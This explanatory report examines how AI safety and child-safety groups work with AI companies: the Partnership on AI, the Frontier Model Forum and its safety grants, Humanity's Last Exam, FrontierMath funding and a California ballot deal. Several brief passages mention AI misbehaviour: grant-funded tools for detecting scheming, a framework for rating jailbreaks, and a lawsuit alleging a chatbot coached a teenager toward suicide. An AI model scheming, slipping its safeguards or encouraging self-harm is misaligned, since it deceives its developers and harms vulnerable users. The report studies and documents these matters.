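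Russell goes further on the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), accusing companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates what at least OpenAI has written. OpenAI says it would relax its requirements only if doing so did not raise the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly acknowledged the change, and it kept its safeguards stronger than its rival's. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

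By the time FLI published the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had each expressed support for the option of a pause. FLI points out that they attached heavy conditions. Companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and none of the three offered to pause first.

All four companies that weakened their commitments answered FLI's 2026 survey, so cooperating with FLI did not stop them from moving away from what it wants. Their grades did not fall much either. Anthropic kept its C+ and Meta's grade rose, even though both made their changes after the December 2025 edition and the reviewers found the retreat from pausing the most troubling development in the industry.

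## The Partnership on AI: companies and advocacy groups in one organisation

FLI grades AI companies from outside, but it also belongs to an organisation that several of them founded. On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, which would study good practice in AI and explain the technology to the public. They said it would not lobby governments (Fortune, 2016). In FLI's article on the launch, Conn quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who found it "encouraging that the industry is taking the initiative".

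At first, only the founders sat on the board. In a press release republished by AmCham Norway, they promised companies and outsiders equal representation. In January 2017 they admitted Apple and appointed six outside directors. MacDailyNews (2017) listed people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the MacArthur Foundation among the six, but also Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. The Partnership counted OpenAI as a non-profit partner at the time. OpenAI is now one of the companies that campaigners most want to restrain, so a non-profit seat did not necessarily go to a critic of the industry.

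Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied existential risk, joined the Partnership on AI in May 2017 with 21 other organisations. The Partnership admitted the Future of Life Institute later that year, together with Amnesty International and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), published in March 2026, still lists FLI as a partner, alongside Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include Anthropic or FHI, which closed in 2024. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were members in 2020 but are no longer listed. It is unclear whether they left in protest or stopped taking part.

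### Who pays and who votes

Companies that join must contribute money every year, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, which lists no such requirement for non-profits. In 2025 companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropy 47%. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* puts total revenue for 2024 at $9.0 million. If revenue was similar in 2025, companies gave about $4.8 million that year.

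The Partnership treats its main company gifts as general support, so that a donor can't pay for a particular project. This stops Microsoft, for example, from commissioning a flattering report on itself, but Microsoft could still give less the next year if it disliked a report. The Partnership has small reserves to absorb such a cut. It spent more than it received in every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. They rose to $7.2 million in 2024, which is still less than it spends in a year.

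The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations. The Partnership's early announcement, *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*, lists a representative for each founding company, except that Google and DeepMind shared a seat. Its later roster, *Our Team*, lists nine directors from companies and nine from elsewhere, counting OpenAI as a company but not the BBC. The other nine include people from the ACLU, universities and the Ford Foundation, but nobody from FLI or another AI safety advocacy group. The closest link to one was IBM's Francesca Rossi, who had advised FLI, and she left the board in August 2025.

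The first two board chairs came from Microsoft and Apple. More recently, the Partnership on AI has chosen board leaders from the BBC, Capital One and the non-profit sector.

The directors approve the overall research strategy and every new member, but they do not decide what individual projects conclude. That rule protects the staff from a company that dislikes a finding, but it also prevents a non-profit director from insisting on a particular conclusion.

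### What members promise

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* page lists eight tenets that members say they will "endeavor to uphold". They include open research, accountability to a broad range of people, and AI that "operates within secure constraints". Like FLI's Asilomar principles, the tenets have no deadlines or penalties. One commits members to oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights. A company that sells facial recognition and a group that wants to ban it can both sign this tenet, because they disagree about which uses violate human rights.

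The Partnership on AI says it is neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation. Its members and staff write guidance that it tries to persuade companies to adopt, but the guidance is not binding. Sometimes it also gets companies to report on the results. For its framework on AI-generated media, 18 supporting organisations submitted case studies, including Google in the final round. The case studies give outsiders claims to check, although the organisations wrote about themselves.

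VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reported that the Partnership published its members' names but rarely revealed which of them had contributed to a policy paper. A reader could therefore know that Amazon was a member without knowing whether Amazon had helped to write a recommendation that affected its business.

### Work on safety-critical AI and powerful models

One of the Partnership's first three working groups dealt with safety-critical AI. The term mainly referred to tools in areas such as medicine and transport, where a mistake can kill someone, but it was broad enough that FHI joined to work on it. As the Oxford Martin School noted in *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017), FHI had already written papers with DeepMind on how to keep an AI system from avoiding human interruption.

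Each working group had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a non-profit. This gave non-profits more say over the drafting than they would have had as outside advisers. But in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), the Partnership's executive director told the US Congress that civil society groups faced particular difficulties because the work was often voluntary. A small charity may have to take someone off a campaign to join a working group, while Google can assign an employee for months. Lyons said the Partnership was preparing a programme to support civil society groups.

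The Partnership later published guidance for companies on deploying foundation models, or large general-purpose models. In 2025 it followed this with a report on how developers document their models' effects after release. The Partnership says that NIST, the American standards agency, cited the report. The Partnership also says it helped shape the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act.

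A voluntary recommendation matters much more once a regulator adopts it, and this is probably the best chance the Partnership's work has of constraining a company. It is hard to tell how much the work has constrained companies in this way, because many organisations contributed to the EU code and the annual report does not identify any passage that came from the Partnership.

Most of the publications the Partnership highlighted for 2025 were about workers, AI-generated media, discrimination and businesses' use of AI. These subjects are serious, but they are quite different from FLI's concern about losing control of AI.

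The Partnership on AI is still growing. It had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to its *Annual report 24* (2025), and added 13 the next year. In October 2025 it launched an expert council meant to support its independence. In February 2026 it announced a forum with the bank JPMorganChase on how businesses govern their use of AI.

### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership in 2019 and resigned on 13 October 2020. It was already wary when it joined, writing that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

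In its resignation letter, Access Now gave three main reasons for leaving. Civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now had seen no sign that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. The members disagreed so much that their joint publications were of little use to a group with firm positions. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never back one.

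Lyons replied through VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a challenge to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. She said the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect and was not always in the best position to take a stance.

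Her point about time was reasonable in 2020, but her evidence was weak. Joining a contest to detect deepfakes doesn't require a company to give up anything it sells, and nobody outside could check the internal changes. The Partnership could take a firm position, as it had when it opposed courts' use of algorithms to assess defendants' risk before trial. But Amazon and Microsoft, which were founding and paying members, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition. That doesn't prove they blocked a position on facial recognition, but it would have made one much harder to agree on.

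Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020. They announced this during the largest protests in US history, while the Partnership had no position on the technology. Public pressure is a more likely explanation than the Partnership's influence.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 without any non-profits. Three of the four already belonged to the Partnership alongside advocacy groups. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations. Members' fees fund it, and its board consists entirely of their representatives, according to its *Our mission* page. Only firms that can show they are able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale may join. Like the Partnership, the Forum says it does not lobby.

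The Forum concentrates on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and one of its tasks is to help companies share information about weaknesses in their models. There is a good argument for keeping such a forum closed, because companies may discuss a dangerous flaw more frankly if no campaigners are present, and publishing the details could help an attacker.

But the founders also promised outsiders a role. At the launch, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* said that an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" would be set up within months. In 2024 the Forum still described the board as a future body that would include people from universities and civil society. The current version of *Our purpose* doesn't mention the board.

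Outsiders can at least comment on some of the Frontier Model Forum's work. In November 2026 the Forum released a system for rating jailbreaks, techniques that get a model past its safeguards, by how much they would help a cyberattacker. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments by email until 21 December, after which the Forum will review them "in consultation with our members". Advocacy groups can therefore suggest changes, but the member companies will help decide whether to make them.

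### Who chooses the AI Safety Fund's grantees

The Frontier Model Forum's founding companies and several philanthropic donors, including FLI director Jaan Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million for outside research. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund at first. For the first grants, in April 2024, it invited particular researchers to apply. Projects had to study models already in use, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Such research can expose a fault in a model, but it comes too late to stop the model's release.

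According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. In December 2025, the Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the grantees were chosen from more than 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. Meridian may have begun the selection, since the fund had called for proposals in late 2024.

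Advocacy groups have no known vote on the grants. Tallinn's donation does not appear to have given FLI a vote, and a board of company representatives oversees the Forum, which now controls the remaining money.

This matters because some grantees examine the companies' own products. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build tools that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. There is no evidence that the companies rejected a project because it might embarrass them. But they could, and outsiders would not find out as long as the Forum keeps the reviewers' names and the rejected proposals private. Publishing the reviewers' names and their ties to the member companies would be an easy way to reduce the doubt.

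### What a seat is worth

Membership in the Partnership gives an advocacy group access to people inside the companies and a chance to influence draft guidance. The Forum offers advocacy groups much less. When Access Now resigned from the Partnership, it acknowledged that it had learned from the discussions.

Membership also doesn't seem to silence advocacy groups. The ACLU, Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned for bans on facial recognition while they belonged to the Partnership alongside companies that sold it. FLI was already a partner when it called for a pause and then a ban, and it has since given Meta, a fellow partner, an F for existential safety. FLI doesn't depend on the Partnership for money, so it would lose little if the companies objected.

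A seat in the Partnership gives an advocacy group no leverage over the companies. The group can't outvote or fine them. It can threaten to leave, but when Access Now left, the Partnership lost one member out of more than 100 and got a few days of bad publicity. If most of the non-profits left together, the Partnership would look like a trade association and might lose the foundations that provide nearly half of its revenue. The non-profits have never made that threat together, and they want such different things that they would struggle to agree on what to demand.

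A research group that wants to improve how companies test their models can benefit a fair amount from membership, because some companies want that too. FLI, however, wants several of its fellow partners to stop building their most ambitious product, and no working group with a company co-chair will recommend that. Membership requires little enough of FLI that it can stay, but it needs governments to impose the ban it wants.

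## Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety: a jointly made test

The Partnership on AI mostly produces guidance, but the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made a test that much of the industry now uses. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very hard academic questions for AI models. Scale's customers include AI companies, so the Center worked with a supplier to the industry it wants governments to regulate.

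By 2024 the best models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular benchmark (a fixed test for AI models) that covers many school and university subjects, so researchers could no longer use it to tell them apart. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, was the lead author of MMLU. According to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, he got the idea for a harder test from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought the existing ones were too easy.

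### How the partners collected the questions

The partners opened a public contest in September 2024. The 50 best questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each, for a total of $500,000. Anyone whose question made the final set could also become a co-author of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025).

Contributors had to supply a question, a short answer that software could check, and a full solution. The question needed one clear answer that a quick web search would not find. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The organisers banned open-ended questions and anything about weapons of mass destruction.

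Before a human reviewer saw a question, the organisers' software tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question that required a written answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening.

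Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organisers and trained reviewers picked the best questions. Scale recruited the reviewers through its Outlier platform, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

The first version had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI. The partners then removed errors that readers had reported and questions that models could answer by searching the web, and settled on 2,500 questions in April 2025. They kept other questions private. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. A few worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and so wrote a small part of a test that would be used on their employers' models.

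### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The first scores in the table come from Phan and colleagues. The GPT-5 score comes from the version the partners published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The other scores come from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, on its page *Humanity's Last Exam* and in its October announcement (2026).

| Model | Tested | Questions | Score |
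|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | Original HLE | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early 2025 | Original HLE | 4.1% |
| o1 | Early 2025 | Original HLE | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Original HLE | 25.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | Original HLE | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | 68% |

HLE-Diamond, also from the Center and Scale, is a refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Its scores are not directly comparable with earlier HLE scores because the partners changed the set of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50%, respectively, on knowledge.

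The first three models in the table were bound to score near zero because the organisers had used them to remove easy questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were not used in the filtering, scored 8.5% and 13.4% on the questions without images. The earliest scores therefore somewhat understate the models' ability, but the filtering can't explain the later rise to more than 50%.

Developers may also have trained their models on the published questions, deliberately or by accident. The partners kept the private set to detect this. If a model did much better on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, it had probably seen the public ones. However, Scale Labs says it does not report scores on the private set, so outsiders can't use them to judge how much of the rise in scores is genuine.

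Phan and colleagues warned that a high score would show expert knowledge of questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own. The test's name suggests more than expert knowledge. In the *Nature* version, the partners used only the initials HLE and no longer called the test the "final" academic benchmark of its kind.

### Errors in the answer key

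In July 2025, researchers at FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, argued that about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

The partners filtered out questions that AI models could answer, which made errors in the test likely. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 800 of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes those 800, leaving 150 sound questions, but keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match the key and is counted as a failure. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 25%. Human reviewers were supposed to catch them, but many of the solutions take an expert far longer than five minutes to check.

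Phan and colleagues replied with their own audits in a later version of their paper. Experts checked a sample of 200 questions, the organisers removed or revised the kinds that had caused trouble, and experts then checked another 200. The experts disagreed with the answer key on an estimated 15.4% of the public set, or about 385 questions. In a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%.

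The gap between 18% and 30% comes partly from how disputes were settled. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and let each question's author answer objections. When they counted every question that a single reviewer disputed, their figure rose from 18% to 25%. They argue that one reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter, and that some answers come from contributors' own unpublished experiments. This is a fair defence of some questions, but outsiders cannot check the answers from unpublished experiments. The auditors also worked at Scale, so the company was evaluating a test it had helped make.

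In a much larger check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Alibaba went through all 2,500 questions and accepted only 668 as they stood. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed the explanation or the wording, and some uncertain questions only needed a specialist the team didn't have, so the combined 1,832 is not a count of wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revisions. Alibaba develops its own models and used models to help find suspect questions, which could have tilted the corrections towards answers that models tend to give, though human experts made the final decisions.

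With this many disputed answers, a lead of two or three points on HLE is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The long rise in scores is more reliable evidence of improvement, because an error in the answer key normally lowers the score of a model that knows the subject.

The partners promised a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. The Center released the latest edition on 17 September 2026, after a year of corrections by its staff and outside experts. This edition also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

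### Who paid, who owns the questions and who runs the leaderboard

IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, says that Scale AI funded the $500,000 prize pool. Phan and colleagues write only that "we establish" it and don't say how the partners split the cost. The consultancy's claim is plausible, since Scale also supplied reviewers and auditors. The prize money went to the contributors, and there is no sign that Scale paid the Center for making the test. If it didn't, the Center could have ended its relationship with Scale without losing a grant, though it would have lost a partner with access to many experts.

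In their accounts of the test, neither partner says who owns the questions. Ownership of the public set hardly matters, because anyone can download it and test any model. The private set is more valuable because whoever holds it could give one company an advantage. The Center released HLE-Rolling, while Scale refers to "our held out set", which suggests that they share control.

Scale runs the leaderboard that Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* calls the official one, so it ranks its current and potential customers. In June 2025 Meta also bought 49% of Scale. Scale could in theory favour a client, but because the questions are public, others can repeat the tests and expose a false score. The best score on Scale's leaderboard is 54.8%, less than a point from the best that Artificial Analysis found on the original questions. It would be harder to detect whether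 Scale had sold a client training data that closely resembled the test.

### What each partner gained

HLE was good advertising for Scale. The companies that buy its data and evaluations also want to know how their models compare on a hard test, and HLE showed that Scale could find experts in more than a hundred subjects. Working with a non-profit that worries about human extinction also made the test look less like a sales tool.

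The Center wanted policymakers to see how fast AI was improving. Phan and colleagues hoped that HLE would give scientists and policymakers "a common reference point" for discussing risks and rules. A jump in scores from 3% to over 50% in less than two years is easy to explain to a legislator. Stanford's *AI Index*, a widely read annual report, cited the test within months. It is much harder to say whether any official changed a policy because of the test. HLE measures what models know, but a legislator deciding on safety rules also needs to know whether companies can control the models.

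The test also helps the companies. Zhai and colleagues note that people cite HLE results as evidence of how well leading models reason, so a safety group has given developers a new way to advertise their progress and a target to aim for. The Center could reply that companies would have improved their models anyway and that the public is better off knowing about the improvement. The general pace of progress probably would have been the same without HLE, since companies had plenty of other tests to aim for.

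### Dan Hendrycks's roles at xAI and Scale AI

In November 2024, while the two partners were still preparing the test, Fortune (2024) reported that Hendrycks, the Center's director, had become an adviser to Scale, reportedly for a salary of $1 a year. The token salary removes one motive for favouring Scale, but any shares would matter more, because a successful test could make the company more valuable. The author list of the HLE paper gives the Center as his only affiliation, so it does not disclose his role at Scale.

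Hendrycks had already become a safety adviser to Musk's company xAI in 2023. He told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took $1 a year, to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's biography *Dan Hendrycks* (April 2025) gives the same terms. He accepted because he thought Musk's wealth would make xAI a leading developer in any case, and he preferred to be there advising on safety. He still considered competition between companies the greatest source of risk.

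xAI's models take the test that Hendrycks helped to create. He would have struggled to help them much, since software grades the answers and the questions are public, and xAI's Grok 2 got only 3.0% in the first round. The tie matters more to the Center's advocacy. An unpaid adviser has no wages to lose but could lose access to Musk, and might go easier on xAI to keep it. Criticism of xAI's competitors also invites suspicion, as when the Center took a public stand against Anthropic in 2026.

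### Gray Swan and SB 1047

Critics had a stronger case against Hendrycks in the summer of 2024, because he then owned part of Gray Swan, a start-up that stood to gain from the California bill SB 1047. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for finding security risks in AI models. The bill addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, its three co-sponsors were the Center's political arm, Encode, and Economic Security Project Action.

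Gray Swan launched publicly in mid-July 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill. Within days, the technology publication Pirate Wires (2024) pointed out that the bill would require audits and that Gray Swan's tools seemed well suited to supplying the data for them. By this argument, Hendrycks was helping to write a law that would bring customers to his own company.

Gray Swan replied that it was not an auditor of legal compliance and never would be, and that its business did not depend on the bill. This addresses only part of the charge, because a developer that expects an audit has more reason to look for weaknesses in its models first and might buy Gray Swan's tools to do so.

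Hendrycks then gave up his whole stake and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. Gray Swan said he did so to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, values the shares at about $20 million. Shares in a newly launched start-up are hard to price, but he probably gave up a lot of money. That is good evidence that he was not backing the bill to get rich, and so are the Center's 2023 warnings about extinction, which came before Gray Swan's launch.

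However, the Center's political arm had already helped draft the bill, and giving up his shares in July could not undo any influence they might have had on the text. Hendrycks should have given up the stake, or at least announced it prominently, before that work began. He still went further than FLI's Jaan Tallinn, who has kept his shares in Anthropic. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so it never brought Gray Swan any business.

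### FrontierMath and OpenAI's undisclosed funding

OpenAI's role in another benchmark from the same period, FrontierMath, was less visible. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, announced this set of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024, when leading models could solve fewer than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

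The funding became a scandal in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained about it in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. A commenter called the funding "an incredibly obvious conflict of interest". According to The Decoder, the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

OpenAI had much more control over FrontierMath than Scale's customers have over HLE. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was holding back. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could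 therefore study most of the benchmark in advance.

There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated. One of its researchers said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. But Epoch could not confirm the score, because it was still preparing the 50 problems when the dispute began. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, told readers he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch could not "vouch for it" until it had run its own test.

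Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. The contract did require OpenAI's permission for a public announcement. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3, so OpenAI was responsible for the public silence. But Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch was responsible for leaving many of them uninformed.

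By 2026 a competitor's model was ahead on the test OpenAI had paid for. In Epoch's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest group of problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Owning the problems evidently did not guarantee OpenAI a lasting lead, though this result can't show whether o3's first score was fair.

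Epoch promised to tell all future contributors, before they start work, which companies are paying and what those companies will be able to see. It also promised to publish this information without being asked. These changes would have let a mathematician refuse to write problems for OpenAI. They did not change who owned the original 300 problems, and OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set.

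## OpenAI and Common Sense Media: a jointly backed law

OpenAI's deal with the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media was public from the start, unlike its funding of FrontierMath. In January 2026 the two announced that they would back the same California ballot measure on children's use of AI. They dropped it within six months. In August the state legislature passed its own law, which borrowed from the measure and was stricter in most respects.

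OpenAI and Common Sense Media had previously worked together on AI guidelines and educational material. That partnership began in 2024, although Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* dates it to 2025. Despite the partnership, Common Sense Media sponsored a bill that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviours. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *AB 1064* (2025), lists these behaviours, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, having sexually explicit conversations, and flattering a child at the expense of accuracy or safety. The definition of a companion chatbot could include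 general-purpose products such as ChatGPT if they simulated a lasting human relationship.

Technology trade groups argued that no general-purpose chatbot could meet this standard. Advice on healthy eating might help most teenagers but reinforce an eating disorder in others, and a chatbot could not distinguish between the two groups. Companies would therefore shut out everyone under 18, the trade groups said. Their objection to the wording was reasonable, since almost any chatbot is foreseeably capable of giving a bad answer.

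Nearly 70 organisations backed the bill by late September 2025, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025), and it passed both houses easily. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October, writing that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these tools. He had just signed a milder bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to AI. He also promised to work on another children's bill in 2026.

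Common Sense Media blamed the industry in a statement titled *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. The lobbying may well have mattered, but Newsom's stated reason was also the strongest argument against the bill.

### Two rival ballot measures

Californians can pass laws by popular vote, without the governor's signature. On 22 October Common Sense Media's founder and chief executive, James Steyer, filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's language, as MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* noted. It would have kept AI products that posed an "unacceptable risk" away from children, allowed new monetary penalties in lawsuits over harm from AI or social media, and banned smartphones in schools.

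OpenAI filed its own measure on 5 December. According to CalMatters, it largely repeated an existing law, SB 243. But it could still have blocked Common Sense Media's measure, because each stipulated that whichever won more votes would prevail. If 55% of voters had approved Common Sense Media's measure and 58% had approved OpenAI's, only OpenAI's would have taken effect, and companies would have carried on much as before. Critics called the filing manipulative.

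On 9 January 2026 the two sides replaced both measures with the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author and welcomed OpenAI's "full support", but the official filing suggests that OpenAI's side was in control. Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) is formally an amendment to OpenAI's chatbot initiative, which Thomas Hiltachk, a partner at the law firm, had submitted earlier. Common Sense Media may have written most of the new text, but it was filed under the initiative that OpenAI's side had created, and only a measure's official proponent can withdraw it.

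OpenAI reportedly committed at least $10 million to the campaign. The joint announcement states that OpenAI supports the measure but does not mention money.

### What the merged measure changed

The table compares the three ballot measures with SB 1119, the law California eventually passed. The entries for Common Sense Media's original measure come from its official summary, the Attorney General of California's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025). The entries for OpenAI's original measure come from press and election-guide accounts.

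| | Common Sense Media's measure, October 2025 | OpenAI's measure, December 2025 | Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, January 2026 | SB 1119, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Not in the summary | Not in the accounts | Companies must estimate users' ages | Companies must determine users' ages or give everyone the child protections |
| Companion chatbots | No access for children to those posing an "unacceptable risk" | Must tell minors they are AI and have a suicide protocol | Open to children, with safeguards against dependence and sexual role-play | Open to children, with no simulated romance and default time limits |
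| Advertising and data | Consent needed to sell data of anyone under 18 | Not in the accounts | No ads based on tracking children across services; parental consent needed to sell data | Same limit on tracking, no targeting with personal information in chats, no sale of chatbot data |
| Independent audits | Not in the summary, which lists risk assessments and labels | Not in the accounts | Every year | By 2029, then every two years; companies with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 |
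| Enforcement | State regulation and lawsuits | Reports to the state's suicide prevention office | Attorney General, with civil penalties | Attorney General and other public prosecutors, with penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child |
| Families' right to sue | Yes, with new monetary penalties | No new right in the accounts | No new right | Yes, for actual harm |

Common Sense Media's biggest concession was giving up the ban on companion chatbots for children. In its January announcement, it still said that these chatbots "are not safe for anyone under 18", but the measure it announced would have let children use them. It also gave up the smartphone ban, a minor concession because a 2024 law already required every school district to limit or prohibit phones by July 2026.

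The loss of the right to sue mattered more, because an attorney general has limited staff and may have other priorities, whereas a family can bring its own case. OpenAI was already facing such cases, including a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT coached him. SB 243 already let people claim at least $1,000 for each violation that injured them, and the merged measure would have rewritten the chapter of state law that contains this right.

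The text was also narrower than the announcement suggested. Common Sense Media said the measure would prevent AI from "simulating romantic relationships" with children, but companies would have had to take "reasonable measures" against romantic role-play only if it involved sexual content or instructions, or materially interfered with a child's real relationships. A chatbot could have told a 13-year-old that it loved her if neither condition applied.

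The risk assessments also relied on a narrow definition. Companies had to assess and reduce the risk of "severe harm", which meant significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Severe depression caused by months of conversation would not have counted if the child was physically unhurt. Other clauses covered some causes of such harm, including chatbots that encouraged eating disorders or cut children off from their friends, but a company could have left depression itself out of its assessment.

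OpenAI also made substantial concessions. A month earlier it had proposed to repeat existing law, and it now supported annual audits at its own expense, yearly risk assessments and penalties. Some of the other duties would have required little more of OpenAI, since it had announced parental controls after the Raine lawsuit, and a law would have made its competitors provide them too. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, gave another reason for the partnership in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. He said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that this sort of trust was vital for the "societal license to be able to operate".

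### Ordinary law or constitutional amendment

The measure would amend California's Business and Professions Code. The Attorney General of California's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) labels it an "initiative statute", which is an ordinary law passed by voters. CalMatters wrongly reported that it would amend the state's constitution, and Padilla's objections rested partly on the same mistake. The measure required 546,651 signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*, but CalMatters gave 874,641, the threshold for a constitutional amendment.

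Padilla's underlying worry was still partly right, because a law that voters pass is harder to change than one the legislature passes. Legislators could have amended the merged measure only with a two-thirds vote and the governor's signature, and only in ways consistent with the measure. John Bennett, who runs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), thought this would make stronger rules difficult or impossible to pass later.

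The two-thirds rule was probably a smaller obstacle than Bennett feared. Despite heavy lobbying, AB 1064 won more than two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, 31 of 40 in the Senate and 60 of 80 in the Assembly, before the governor vetoed it. The consistency requirement could have caused more trouble, because a company might have argued in court that a tougher amendment, such as a new right to sue, contradicted what voters had approved.

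### The argument over the deal

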